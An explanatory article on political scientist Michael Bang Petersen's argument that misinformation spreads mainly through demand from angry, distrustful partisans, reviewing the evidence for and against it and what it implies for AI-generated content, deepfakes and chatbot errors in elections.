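# Michael Bang Petersen on misinformation as a demand problem, and what it implies for AI-generated content

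## What does Petersen argue, and what does "demand" mean here?

Michael Bang Petersen is a Danish political scientist at Aarhus University, where he is a professor. He studies politics through evolutionary psychology, which explains habits of mind by the problems they solved for human ancestors, and much of his research concerns hostility and false rumours on social media. He is one of the scholars working on Magtudredningen 2.0, the second Danish inquiry into power and democracy (the first ended in 2003). He lectured on the inquiry in Oslo in August 2026, and Åsnes (2026), in *Fann forfall i demokratiet*, describes him as surprised at how weak Danish democracy had become. His fullest recent account of misinformation is a book he wrote for the inquiry with the media researcher Anja Bechmann. *Når sociale platforme udfordrer demokratiet* ("When social platforms challenge democracy"; Petersen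 and Bechmann, 2026) traces how hateful and false political content spreads.

Petersen argues that political misinformation spreads mainly because some people have a use for it. These few people are already angry about politics before they go online, distrust the institutions that could correct them, and share what hurts the other side. In his view, the quantity of false material matters less, because most people who see it neither change their minds nor share it.

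### The terms, and the picture Petersen rejects

Petersen and Bechmann use "misinformation" to mean verifiably false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends harm. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads to do harm. Researchers can rarely establish intent without asking the sender, so most large studies count misinformation regardless of motive.

Explanations of why misinformation spreads divide roughly into supply-side and demand-side views. Supply-side views attribute most of its spread and harm to the amount, quality and distribution of false content, while demand-side views attribute most of the spread to people's motives, identities and distrust. Petersen and Bechmann write of an "active demand" for misinformation (*aktiv efterspørgsel* in the Danish) among a small number of individuals. The word "demand" can mislead, since hardly anyone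 looks for stories they believe are false. These individuals want material that damages an opponent, supports a grievance or rallies their friends, and a false story often does that better than a true one.

The opposite view, known as the "hypodermic needle" theory, is an old one in media research. It treats the audience as patients who are injected with harmful content and do not resist its effects. Petersen and Bechmann see this view today whenever people describe users as victims of greedy platforms, sly algorithms and foreign states. They respond that a century of research has shown that media can influence people, but also that people come to media with their own needs and motives. Petersen and Bechmann consider it "practically impossible" (translated from the Danish) to move users who are not already disposed to move, where the press is free and citizens can choose among outlets.

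Petersen also disputes a milder explanation, that people share falsehoods through ignorance or by accident. In 2014 the Danish philosopher Vincent Hendricks attributed online abuse to inexperience. He argued that people had talked face to face for thousands of years but online for only about ten, and had not yet learned how to behave there. Petersen and Bechmann reply that people who are hostile online are much the same offline. In one interview study of 25 Danes who had been hostile on social media, 22 expressed no regret. The study concerns hostility, but Petersen and Bechmann extend the point to misinformation because both come largely from the same users.

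### From frustration to sharing

Petersen and Bechmann argue that the causes start outside the platforms, with inequality. In an unequal society people have more to gain by rising in rank, so more of them develop personalities intensely focused on it, and conflict grows at every level. Inequality also provokes those who already care about rank and feel that others deny them the respect they deserve. In American studies such people are lonelier than average, place themselves near the bottom of society and feel stuck there. They blame the elites. At the extreme they have what Petersen calls a "need for chaos", a wish to tear down the political order in the hope that something better follows. He measures this wish by survey.

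The authors base the link to inequality on a survey of thirty countries. The share of respondents who said they had been targets of online hate ranged from 17% in Denmark to 46% in Turkey, and it tended to be higher in less equal and less democratic countries. This is a correlation across countries, and it again concerns hostility. It fits the first step of the argument but doesn't prove that inequality produces the people who spread false stories.

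Distrust then shapes what these people read through selective exposure, the habit of choosing information that fits what one already believes. Petersen and Bechmann think that distrust of politicians and the press is often more a cause of meeting misinformation than a result of it. Someone who has already decided that the newspapers lie looks for a group where others agree, finds false stories there, and shares them to intimidate political enemies and mobilize like-minded people. "They log on to social platforms because they are angry", Petersen and Bechmann write (translated from the Danish).

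### What a falsehood can do without persuading anyone

Well before the book, Petersen had asked why a false story would be useful among people who already agree. Petersen, Osmundsen and Tooby (2020) begin with animals in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Conflict and the Functions of Falsehood*. Two stags that roar at each other and then walk side by side are each trying to win without a fight, so each benefits from seeming bigger than he is and from not being fooled by his rival. Defences therefore evolve against every trick, and if bluffing became too common, animals would ignore the signal altogether. This limits deceit between enemies. Human conflict, however, is mostly between groups, and the members of a group share an interest in winning. If a false story helps them win, teller and listener both benefit, and neither has a reason to resist it.

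The group needs the story to coordinate its members. In an interview with Salon in August 2021, Petersen distinguished a group's interests from its attention. Members may all dislike a rival group but still have to agree that now is the time to deal with it, and how. Coordination is harder in a conflict than in other joint work. Raising a barn takes a fixed amount of effort, but a group in a conflict needs more than its rival can muster, so the amount required keeps changing. Members must all attend to the same threat at once and know that the others are doing so too.

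Petersen and colleagues take their main illustration from Donald Horowitz's *The Deadly Ethnic Riot* (2001), a review of massacres around the world. Horowitz found that similar rumours circulated before the killing, in which the enemy held the group in contempt, was powerful and was about to attack. The more gruesome the atrocities in the rumours, the worse the massacre that followed. Petersen and colleagues conclude that the rumours served to suggest how much violence the group should use, regardless of what the enemy had done.

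The story need not be false. The authors say explicitly that the mind has no built-in purpose of spreading misinformation; in such a moment people do not select stories by their truth. But false stories have practical advantages. Real events are seldom gruesome enough to get everybody's attention. A claim about something that happened in secret or far away is hard to refute, so corrections do little to slow it. And a person who adds "I don't know whether this is true but..." protects their own reputation, and the authors expect the story to lose little of its force.

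A false belief can also show loyalty to a group. Accepting an evident truth doesn't reveal whose side a person is on, because anyone can do it. But hardly anyone arrives alone at a claim that outsiders find absurd, and professing one that outsiders find offensive cuts a person off from other groups. Petersen and his co-authors give the antisemitic legend of ritual murder as an example. Petersen also mentioned the QAnon conspiracy theory to Salon and, as a milder case, the Christian doctrine of the Trinity. Leaders can also use an obvious untruth to show dominance. Petersen's example was the claim that Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 drew a larger crowd than Barack Obama's, which anyone could see was wrong. In his view, the claim was effective because making such an obviously false statement showed that the speaker did not care what the other side thought.

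Antoine Marie and Petersen argue in *Political conspiracy theories as tools for mobilization and signaling* that a conspiracy story may serve these social purposes best when people sincerely endorse it, so serving them does not make the believers hypocrites.

The theory is still largely a set of hypotheses. Petersen and colleagues wrote that they did not seek to offer firm evidence for it, or for the idea that natural selection produced the psychology they describe. Petersen told Salon that the next step was to find out which parts are correct. The evolutionary part is probably the easiest to give up, because rumours could coordinate a crowd in this way even if people had learned the habit from their culture.

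Petersen and Bechmann apply the theory to the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021. They write that false claims of election fraud helped bring people to a particular place at a particular time with the specific aim of storming Congress. The claims could do this without creating anyone's hostility towards the political system. They make a similar distinction about Edgar Welch, who took a rifle to a Washington pizzeria because of "Pizzagate", a false story that leading Democrats ran a paedophile ring from its basement. Without the story, Welch would hardly have driven to that restaurant on that day. It is less clear that he would have trusted politicians, been less ready for violence or voted for Hillary Clinton.

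The storming of the Capitol is an imperfect example of demand. Distrust may explain who was ready to go, but someone had to supply the story of a stolen election, and its most prominent source was the sitting president. In *Hvorfor er den politiske samtale på sociale medier så fjendtlig?* ("Why is the political conversation on social media so hostile?"), an essay that grew out of the inquiry's workshops in 2024, Petersen also counts the storming among the events that would probably have gone differently without the internet and social media.

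### The motor and the accelerators

In their 2026 book, Petersen and Bechmann describe social platforms as an ecosystem of ordinary users, activist and professional users, platform companies and regulators, each with some power over what people see. They call the activists the "motor". These are a hard core of roughly one per cent of users who post most of the hateful and false political content. They call the audience, politicians and the platforms the "accelerators", which carry that content from small extreme networks to millions of people.

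Some of the false stories that the activists spread come from states engaged in hybrid warfare and website owners seeking advertising money. These actors may use bots (automated accounts) to fake early interest in a story so that an algorithm promotes it. According to Petersen and Bechmann, they have far more success when the story relates to an existing conflict, because the activists then pass it on of their own accord.

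Ordinary users mostly just read, but they help in two ways. They rarely report what they see, since each can leave that to somebody else, and they pay attention to it, like drivers who slow down to stare at a crash on the other side of the motorway, as Petersen and Bechmann put it. In a large review of earlier research, every additional word that appealed to moral feelings raised a post's expected number of shares by 13%. Ordinary users do sometimes share a false story themselves. Petersen and Bechmann attribute this to carelessness, an explanation they reject for the activists, and say these users act on a strong emotion before they have stopped to think.

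Politicians' posts give the activists a forum, and the comment threads under them attract more attacks than most other places on Facebook. Politicians also set the tone, and when Danish politicians attack opponents in a post, the number of hateful comments rises by 660%. One anonymous member of the Danish parliament said that appealing to people's baser instincts could bring in 1,000 to 1,500 likes. The authors worry more about half-truths from politicians than about those from activists, since politicians have more followers and more trust among their own supporters.

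The platforms contribute partly by neglect. When researchers in a European project reported illegal hate speech to the companies, Facebook removed 15% of it in Denmark and X removed 27%. The algorithms also contribute by giving people more of what they already look at, so a YouTube user who searches for conspiracy material gets more of it and, to some extent, more extreme versions. They also shift everyone's feed in the same direction. After Meta reduced political content in 2023, traffic from Facebook to news sites fell by 48% worldwide, and in 2025 the company brought political content back.

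Many of these figures measure hostility or political content in general, so they are better evidence that politicians and platforms can amplify conflict than that the same mechanisms amplify falsehood to the same degree.

Even so, the model includes distribution as well as demand. Demand drives the content, while distribution determines how many people see it. Each reinforces the other because the algorithms learn from what holds people's attention. Petersen and Bechmann also accept part of the needle theory, saying that platforms that collect data on each user have a stronger means of influence than older media had. In their book, they assign the companies more responsibility than Petersen did in his own essay. There, he called social media first and foremost a tool that spreads the activists' content, and wrote that researchers knew less about the role of algorithms.

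### The remedies

Most of this content is legal, and Petersen and Bechmann see a dilemma between protecting the freedom of those who post it and protecting the many people who withdraw from debate, or lose track of what is true, because of it. They have little hope of changing the activists directly, since activists share it on purpose. But the number of activists depends on how tense society is, so Petersen and Bechmann ask politicians to solve the problems that leave some citizens extremely frustrated. They name taxation, redistribution and welfare as policies that affect the tone of public debate. No other remedy follows so directly from a demand-side view, but it is slow, and they do not estimate how much misinformation it would prevent.

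Political restraint is a collective action problem. One politician's restraint changes nothing if everyone else keeps attacking, and if everyone else stops, an attack earns even more attention than before. Each politician therefore does best to keep attacking, and only a mutual agreement could change that. The authors think Denmark's tradition of compromise might make such an agreement possible, though voters would still decide which behavior to reward. Politicians could also moderate their own comment threads, which takes staff and time.

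Of the proposals, user control over feeds deals most neatly with the dilemma. People could set for themselves how much hostile, misleading or AI-generated material they see. Activists would keep the right to speak, but others would have no duty to listen. The drawback is that citizens would have less of a common conversation.

Petersen and Bechmann want platforms to moderate more, make borderline content less visible without necessarily deleting it, and rank reliable information higher. They doubt that platforms will do this voluntarily, because neither users nor advertisers have left in large numbers when platforms relaxed their rules. They therefore favor regulation, above all enforcing existing European Union laws such as the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and researchers' access to platform data. American pressure, including the threat of tariffs, makes this difficult.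 They also want governments to support fact-checkers and edited news media, require clear labels on AI-generated content, and fund leisure and cultural activities that give people better alternatives to watching arguments on Facebook.

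## What evidence supports the demand-side view?

The demand-side view includes two testable claims: people who spread false stories do so mainly for political reasons, rather than because somebody fooled them, and most other people who see those stories keep the opinions they had. Petersen gathered much of the evidence for the first claim himself but relies largely on other researchers for the second. The evidence concerns content that people made, and most of it dates from before ChatGPT made generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) widely available in 2022.

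### What Twitter users shared, and why

The central study, *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing* (Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues, 2021), combined a survey of American Twitter (now X) users with a record of what they had posted. Petersen and Bechmann were among its co-authors. The polling company YouGov recruited about 2,300 participants between mid-December 2018 and mid-January 2019. The participants answered questions about their party, their feelings towards Republicans and Democrats, their political knowledge and their ability to think analytically rather than intuitively. With their permission, the researchers collected 2.7 million of their tweets and checked the links against lists of mainstream news sites and sites known to publish false news.

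The researchers tested three explanations for why people share false news. People might do it out of ignorance, because they want to share the truth but scroll quickly without thinking. They might want to disrupt the existing order. Or they might be partisans who share whatever praises their own side or damages the other, even when they suspect it is untrue.

Partisan hostility had the most support as an explanation for sharing false political news. People who reported hating their political opponents were the most likely to share it, and the relationship was strongest among Republicans who disliked Democrats. The wish to disrupt had some support. Ignorance explained very little, since political knowledge and analytical thinking were largely unrelated to how much false news a person shared. Petersen and Bechmann add that heavy sharers know more about politics than average and are more skilled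 online.

Hostility also predicted how much mainstream news people shared. In the Brookings commentary *How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news*, three of the authors, Osmundsen, Petersen and Bor, inferred that partisans treat a false story as one more piece of useful material, and that someone who learned to share only true stories could still choose ones that gave a distorted picture of the other side. They concluded that the main concern was a polarized society rather than the platforms. Brookings disclosed that Facebook had funded independent research by Petersen and Bor.

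The finding about ignorance depends partly on whether one counts the number of false stories people share or the proportion. Petersen and Bechmann also cite work by Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who found that people whose news sharing contains a high proportion of false stories tend to be less reflective. Suppose one person shares 200 news stories, ten of them false, and another shares two, one of them false. The first spreads ten times as many false stories, but the second is worse at telling what is true. Partisan motives may explain most of the false stories shared, even if carelessness explains many of the occasional mistakes.

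### How few people share it

False news made up a small part of what the users posted. Of the 2.7 million tweets, 85,344 linked to national news sites, and 3,269 of these linked to a site with a history of publishing false news. That is about 4% of the news links and 0.12% of all the tweets.

Petersen's later accounts of the study give different figures. In his 2024 essay, he put the share at 0.001% of all posts during the 2016 election. This is about a hundred times too low, probably because he wrote the fraction 0.001 as a percentage. The 2026 book gives 4% of tweets, which is correct only for tweets that link to news. The two accounts also give different dates. The book's table lists December 2018 to January 2019, which is when YouGov recruited the participants. The tweets go back further and cover more than the 2016 election.

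One per cent of the users posted 75% of the links to false-news sites, and 11% posted all of them. Sharing of reliable news was also uneven, but less so, with 1% of users posting 30% of the links. Because 1% of the sample of 2,300 is only about 23 people, the 75% figure could have been quite different if a few heavy sharers had declined to take part.

Other studies find a small, active minority. During the 2020 presidential election, 26% of Americans visited at least one untrustworthy website. Most of them visited only one, presumably by accident, while a few visited a great many. On Danish Twitter, 1% of users wrote more than 80% of the hateful posts. In open Danish Facebook groups, 0.2% of users wrote 30% of the hateful content.

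These numbers show that superspreaders exist, but not what motivates them. A paid propagandist would also post far more than everyone else, and superspreaders supply the misinformation that the rest of the audience sees. The Twitter study is evidence of demand because its survey connects sharing to the feelings of people who agreed to answer questions about themselves.

Not everyone who posts a false claim supports it. Researchers examined 9,345 Danish tweets about face masks during the pandemic and found that 5% referred to misinformation. Half of those tweets rejected it, often by mocking people who believed it.

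### Why Republicans shared more

Most of the false stories in the Twitter study favoured Republicans, and Republicans shared most of them. One possible reason is that Republicans care less about editorial standards. Osmundsen and his co-authors preferred another explanation. To test it, they collected more than 500,000 headlines from the front pages of popular news sites between 2016 and 2019. They used a computer program to rate how negative each headline was, and noted which party's politicians the headline mentioned.

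Centrist and pro-Democratic mainstream outlets were more negative about Republican politicians than Democratic ones, while pro-Republican mainstream outlets were equally negative about both. Only the pro-Republican false-news sites were consistently more negative about Democrats. A Democrat who wanted a story to use against Republicans could therefore find one in an ordinary newspaper, while a Republican who wanted one to use against Democrats had to look outside the mainstream press.

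If this is right, members of both parties want the same thing but differ in the supply available to them. This finding, from one of the main studies behind the demand-side view, is also an important qualification to it. Motives explain why people look for damaging stories, but the available outlets help determine whether the stories they find are false.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. The program measured tone, and a negative headline may be fair. The authors warned that the Trump presidency was an unusual time and that the imbalance may have come from reality rather than the press. Republicans may also have cared less about accuracy, which the headline data cannot rule out. A separate Twitter study, *Right and left, partisanship predicts (asymmetric) vulnerability to misinformation*, also found that misinformation sharing rose strongly with partisanship on the right and more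 weakly on the left.

### Does hostility cause the sharing?

In PsyPost's *New study suggests that people share fake news on Twitter* (2021), the researchers acknowledged that their data were correlational and that they were reluctant to make strong causal claims. They had also studied only one platform in one unusually polarized country. Some of the tweets predate the survey answers, so years of sharing hostile stories could have produced some of the hostility the survey measured. *Right and left* points out that strong partisans also tend to belong to like-minded networks, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their convictions from the effect of what their contacts show them.

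Experiments test causes more directly, and at least one counts against Petersen's account. In *The Effects of Accuracy Salience and Affective Polarization on Truth Discernment*, Calianos, Byles and colleagues (2021) varied people's affective polarization, or dislike of the other political side's supporters. This had no measurable effect on their intentions to share true or false news, or on the difference between the two. Reminding people about accuracy did help those who reported sharing political material favour true stories over false ones, as one would expect if carelessness were part of the problem.

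This weakens the claim that hostility is the primary motive, at least for ordinary people. It is a poorer test of what drives superspreaders, because a sample of a thousand people would contain only about ten of them if the one per cent figure is right, and an experimenter cannot easily create or remove an enmity that has built up over years. People may also post things they would not admit to an experimenter. Even so, defenders of the polarization account have to explain why hostility predicts sharing so well when changing it seems to make no difference.

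A related motive has better causal evidence. In *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, Marie and Petersen (2025) combined a field study of 1,308 Twitter users with two online experiments (1,735 and 1,637 people). They found that people share partisan news more when they believe their audience agrees with them. This fits Petersen's idea that political stories help to rally allies, although a partisan story may well be true.

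### The need for chaos, and hostility offline

Partisan hostility cannot explain why people who despise both parties share hostile political rumours. Petersen, Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux (2023) studied such people and linked the motives for sharing these rumours to a need for chaos. According to Petersen and Bechmann's summary of this and related research, the people most inclined to spread such material seek respect through intimidation, enjoy harming others, have little empathy and will take large risks for status. They also spread conspiracy theories online and support political violence. Petersen and Bechmann think that far fewer people hold such extreme views in Denmark than in the United States.

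Partisan hostility and the need for chaos are both forms of demand, but they should lead to different behavior. Partisans should avoid sharing rumors that hurt their own side, while people who want the whole system to fall have no reason to. The Twitter study found weaker support for disruption as a motive, which suggests that partisans account for more of the sharing, at least on that platform. The evidence on the need for chaos is again correlational. A wish to see everything collapse might lead people to conspiracy theorists, but it might also develop from spending time among them.

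Bor and Petersen (2022) tested whether the online setting itself makes people hostile, based on what they called the mismatch hypothesis, the idea that human psychology suits face-to-face conversation and works badly online. In their surveys, people who said they were hostile in online political discussions also said they were hostile face to face. Antisocial personality traits were strongly related to both. Petersen and Bechmann report that research in Denmark, the United States and many other countries shows the same close match between online and face-to-face hostility.

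The match depends on people describing themselves honestly, but official records give it some independent support. Danes who were hostile on Twitter were slightly more likely than other users to appear in the criminal register. They also tended to have higher school grades and to come from richer, better-educated homes. The evidence on family background does establish the order of events, since their childhoods came before their tweets, but it does not show that a comfortable home makes people hostile. Petersen and Bechmann's explanation is that people with more resources are more engaged in politics, and that political engagement drives this kind of content.

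This seems to conflict with the picture of lonely Americans who feel stuck at the bottom of society. Both may be accurate, since a person from a good home can still feel denied the status they deserve, but the evidence comes from different studies in different countries.

Petersen argues that online debate feels much worse than offline debate, even if people are no worse online, because hostility is more visible there. The most hostile people are also the keenest to take part, and everybody on a platform can watch them. In one Danish survey, 23% of Facebook users said they had personally received hateful comments, but 88% had seen a stranger receive them.

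### Does exposure change minds?

People who get their information from social platforms are more likely to believe false claims. The platforms may have misled them, but the cause may also be selective exposure, in which people who are already distrustful seek out false stories. A survey would then find heavy social media use and false beliefs in the same people, even if the stories had not changed what anyone believed. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need to know what people believed beforehand or, better, randomly assign who sees the stories.

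Selective exposure does not explain everything people see. A study of Facebook in the European Union and Britain between 2017 and 2022 found that 41-year-old women saw the most misinformation, and nearly the same group saw the most of everything else. Many people probably come across false stories simply because they spend a lot of time on the platform.

Few experiments test the effects of misinformation directly, because deliberately misleading people raises ethical problems. Petersen and Bechmann therefore rely on research about political persuasion more generally. Their main source is an analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) of 49 field experiments on American election campaigns. In such experiments, researchers randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts, so any later difference between them and other voters should come from the contact. Kalla and Broockman concluded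 that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on how Americans voted in general elections. A later study of social media advertising in the 2020 presidential campaign found only a modest effect.

Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Americans whose social media feeds exposed them to Russian propaganda accounts during the 2016 election and found no effect of that exposure.

The campaign experiments are the strongest evidence about cause, but they don't directly test misinformation. By the time of a general election, most voters know which party they support and campaigns on both sides compete for their attention, so they may be harder to persuade than people who hear a false claim about an unfamiliar disease. The Russian study is closer to the subject, but exposure in 2016 was not randomly assigned. Neither result is much evidence on whether a rumour can mobilize people who already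 believe it, the effect Petersen's theory emphasizes.

Petersen and Bechmann also cite research on Nazi Germany. Hitler's speeches did surprisingly little to increase support for the party, and propaganda mainly affected people who were already inclined towards it. This fits the demand-side view well, but the same research found that indoctrination did occur, mostly through schools. Even if a population resists speeches, pupils may still absorb what teachers repeat for years, particularly when they are young and have no alternative.

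The authors conclude that a single piece of misinformation very probably has a very small effect, especially in a country with strong news media, but that the effect may grow among people who see such material continually. In his 2024 essay, Petersen also noted that some studies find an influence on attitudes and that researchers fiercely dispute the matter.

### Events and countries

If tensions outside the platforms drive what people post, hostility should rise when political events heighten those tensions. In a study that followed American Twitter users from late 2019 to early 2021, hostility peaked in the days after the murder of George Floyd and the storming of the Capitol. Misinformation surged in a similar way, with Europeans seeing more of it on Facebook around the outbreak of the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This timing is good evidence that events outside the platforms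 matter, but it doesn't separate demand from supply, because a crisis gives propagandists new material at the same time as it makes other people angry.

The thirty-country survey of online hate, in which Denmark ranked lowest and Turkey highest, extends the argument from events to whole societies. Online hate was linked with inequality and weak democracy, but there were exceptions. Singapore ranked second lowest, just below Sweden and Norway, and respondents in Algeria and Iraq reported less hate than Americans did. Countries also differ in how much people use social media, what they regard as hateful and how freely they can argue about politics, and any of these differences could affect the answers.

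The comparison is thinner for false news but supports the same conclusion. In 2018, 9% of Danes said they had seen fake news in the past week, the lowest figure among 37 countries. Denmark was also among the European countries where Facebook users saw the least misinformation, although it has few fact-checkers to identify it. Low inequality may explain these figures, but so may Denmark's trusted news media, which can correct false stories before they spread widely.

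Danish politicians do not fit the pattern, since they were among the European politicians most inclined to share unreliable sources on Twitter between 2017 and 2022. Evidently, a fairly equal society whose citizens have little appetite for false news can still have politicians with a considerable appetite for it.

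## Does the argument mean that generative AI will change little?

Generative AI makes false stories, pictures and recordings cheap to produce. Some researchers, relying partly on Petersen's studies, conclude that this will matter little because people's motives explain most of the spread of misinformation. Petersen and Bechmann do not draw that conclusion in their 2026 book.

### The inference in numbers

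Let D be the number of false stories that people in a country want to read each day, and S the number they can find. They can't read more than either number, so they read the smaller of the two, min(D, S). Suppose they want 1,000 stories and can find 5,000. They read 1,000, and they would still read 1,000 if AI multiplied the supply by ten, to 50,000.

This reasoning fails if AI raises demand. Suppose chatbots write stories that suit people's grievances so well that people now want 1,500 stories instead of 1,000. Consumption then rises by half, although supply was never the limit.

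The argument also fails if supply was already short. In a small language, or on a narrow subject such as one town's mayor, people might want 1,000 stories but find only 200. A tenfold increase in supply, to 2,000, would then raise consumption from 200 to 1,000.

Finally, people come across falsehoods that they did not look for. Suppose users scroll past a million posts a day, of which 1,000 are false. AI then multiplies the number of false posts by ten, while the number of true posts stays the same. If the platform picks posts at random, about 9,900 of the next million that users see will be false. Real platforms do not pick at random, so the increase depends on what their algorithms and moderators let through.

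Even where the reasoning holds, it covers only how many false stories people read. It leaves out whether they still believe the true ones.

### Quantity, quality and personalization

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They responded to fears that AI would produce more misinformation, make it better, and tailor it to each reader.

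The researchers answered the concern about quantity with the argument from demand. More supply matters only if false stories are scarce or if many people want some that they cannot find, and the researchers saw no evidence of either. Falsehoods were already easy to make, and many went unnoticed. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online all over the world, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that local demand explains the difference. To describe the people who seek out misinformation, the researchers cited the Twitter study that Petersen co-wrote.

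The reply works best for large languages and national politics. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, later accepted that AI-made content could have more effect where little other information circulates, though they saw no clear reason it would do better than authentic content. Danish has only about six million speakers, and a foreign propagandist once needed a good translator to reach them. It is unclear how much unmet demand exists in a language of that size.

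On quality, Simon, Altay and Mercier pointed out that Photoshop had long made convincing fakes possible. Many propagandists don't bother to make them, perhaps because a polished picture can look less authentic than a rough one. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would hardly notice if the fakes improved. AI can also help journalists. Since false content is so rare, its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to outweigh it. But this is a demanding test, because a forged recording released just before polling day could do harm without outweighing everything else voters read.

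They distinguished between writing a personalized message and delivering it. AI can write a different advertisement for every voter, but someone must still pay to put each one in front of the right person, and targeted political advertising has small effects anyway. They added that language models held no direct information about their users, but by 2025, as Simon and Altay noted, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini could remember a user's preferences, and models could guess people's location and occupation from their writing on Reddit. Simon and Altay still expected little effect, partly because experiments had not found tailored messages from GPT-4 to be more persuasive than generic ones.

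The point about delivery depends on the assumption that AI makes content but does not help distribute it. Petersen and Bechmann list AI agents among the tools that states and political organizations use to gain visibility. If such agents can pass for interested users, AI also makes it easier to reach people who were not looking for the material.

### The elections of 2023 and 2024

Nearly half of the world's population could vote in 2023 and 2024, and many commentators expected deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that pass as real) to disrupt elections. Simon and Altay collected counts of the deepfakes that appeared.

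| Where | What researchers or fact-checkers examined | How much involved AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | fewer than 24 messages, about 1% |
| Britain | viral AI-enabled disinformation and deepfakes | 16 cases |
| EU and France | the same | 11 cases in total |
| Bangladesh | content that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| United States | examples of election misinformation | about 6% |
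| Meta's platforms worldwide | misinformation that fact-checkers identified | less than 1% |

Simpler methods, such as putting false captions on real pictures, were far more common. Ritu Kapur, an Indian media entrepreneur, said that India had not needed AI for misinformation because politicians supplied plenty. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined a worldwide collection of AI uses in elections and found that half were not deceptive. The deceptive content in the other half would have been cheap to produce without AI.

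Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election looked like a more serious case. Two days before the vote, a fake audio clip spread that seemed to implicate the pro-European candidate in election fraud. The pro-Russian candidate, Robert Fico, won. Simon and Altay reply that distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia probably explain both the result and the clip's popularity. This demand-side explanation is plausible, but it does not rule out that the clip changed some votes when only two days were left to correct it.

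The counts include only the fakes fact-checkers recognize, and a false claim written by a chatbot looks much like one a person typed. Low use in 2024 is also weak evidence of what skilled users could do with AI. American campaigns mostly used it for small tasks such as drafting emails, and many staff did not know how to do more. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on those elections, though not subtler ones. Their conclusion is sound for 2024, but campaigns have since had two years to learn and now have much better systems.

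Denmark had a similar experience in the European Parliament election of June 2024. *AI-kloner og falske valgplakater* (2025), a report by the Danish digital ministry, found that users shared few political deepfakes on social media. "Cheapfakes" of Danish politicians, made with simple editing, were more common.

Low demand is one explanation, but the parties may also have held back. Six days before the vote, nine of them had signed *Foreløbig politisk linje for brug af deepfakes i politisk kommunikation og valgkampe* (2024), a provisional common line on deepfakes in campaigns. It warned that they could undermine trust in democracy and affect election results. The Danish People's Party and Liberal Alliance were not among the nine, and social media users commented on supposed deepfake videos from both.

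### Misinformation that nobody asked for

Petersen and Bechmann wrote after these elections and are more worried. They cite a fake video from March 2022 in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, seemed to surrender, and calls in early 2024 that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon made the stock market dip. The traders who reacted to it wanted accurate news, not support for a grievance, and were briefly misled.

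The authors' more original concern is chatbots. A chatbot works by predicting which word is likely to come next, so its text seems authentic but is not necessarily true. In their view, the possibility of misinformation is therefore built into the technology. Errors can arise because the training data are out of date or slanted towards certain ideologies, products or cultures. States and interest groups can encourage this slant by making material that suits them easy to find. Users add to the problem when they prefer friendly answers to accurate ones, and some use the models to deceive on purpose.

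Petersen and Bechmann call the resulting risk "systemic misinformation". They mean that on platforms where human editors check little of the content, people can never be sure whether it is true. People then spend more time checking other sources or, at worst, come to distrust all information.

The demand-side view neatly fits only users who prefer a friendly answer. Someone who asks a chatbot when the polls close wants the right time, and a wrong answer misinforms them even if they feel little hatred for the other party. Petersen's research on partisans and people with a need for chaos has little bearing on such cases.

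Simon, Altay and Mercier mostly set chatbot errors aside because they saw no clear way for an honest user's mistake to spread and endanger society. Simon and Altay discussed them more fully. In a 2024 survey of six countries, including Denmark, 24% of respondents had used generative AI to get information and 5% to get the latest news. In a larger survey in 2025, the figure for news was 7%. Tests before the 2024 elections in the United States and the European Union found that chatbots often gave inaccurate answers about voting, though chatbots did somewhat better in a test in Britain.

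Simon and Altay reply that friends and colleagues also get things wrong, and people cope with that without changing their politics. They expect chatbots to be more accurate on average than some of the sources people use now. The comparison with friends is less reassuring when one company's chatbot gives millions of people the same wrong answer, because friends tend to make different mistakes. Simon and Altay also recognize that a chatbot could do harm by taking people's time away from better sources.

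### Can people recognize a fake?

Petersen and Bechmann consider it the central problem that AI-made content is now so good that people struggle to tell whether AI was involved. They cite four studies:

- **Text.** Participants in a 2024 study correctly identified 61% of human texts and 53% of AI texts, where guessing would give 50%. Analytical thinkers did better.
- **Images.** Hove, Adler-Nissen and colleagues (2024), a group that included Bechmann, tested Danes on pictures of celebrities, crises and ordinary objects. On average the participants did no better than chance, though younger people and those who had tried an AI service were better than others.
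- **Video.** In 2021, participants judged 57.6% of videos correctly and overestimated their own skill. Warning people about the dangers of deepfakes did not help.
- **A fake Obama.** In a 2020 study of a deepfake of Barack Obama, 50.8% of viewers were not fooled. Many were left unsure, however, and this uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

All four used the technology of 2024 or earlier. People have had more practice since then, but the fakes have also improved, so these results probably overstate how well an unaided viewer can spot fakes today.

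Simon and Altay would not find this decisive, because they think people judge a video mainly by who shares it. A blurred clip from the BBC convinces more people than a sharp one from a stranger, since viewers trust the BBC to have checked it. This is a good reply for news from an established outlet, but it is weaker on social platforms, where, as Petersen and Bechmann observe, content can spread quickly among ordinary users because they trust their friends. Those friends have seldom checked the video.

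### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes can deceive people, but the possibility of such fakes also helps anyone who wants to deny something real, which researchers call the liar's dividend. During the 2024 American campaign, a viral claim held that Kamala Harris had faked photographs of a crowd at her plane. The supposed evidence was that the plane's side did not reflect any people. The Atlantic Council (2024) explained that the plane was angled away from the crowd. Thousands of people had been there, and journalists had taken their own pictures.

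Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that such denials do not depend on AI. Donald Trump questioned the "Access Hollywood" tape, a recording of his own voice, years before ChatGPT existed. In their view, a denial succeeds when the audience already trusts the speaker or shares the speaker's politics. This is again an argument from demand, since supporters who want an excuse will accept one even if it is unconvincing.

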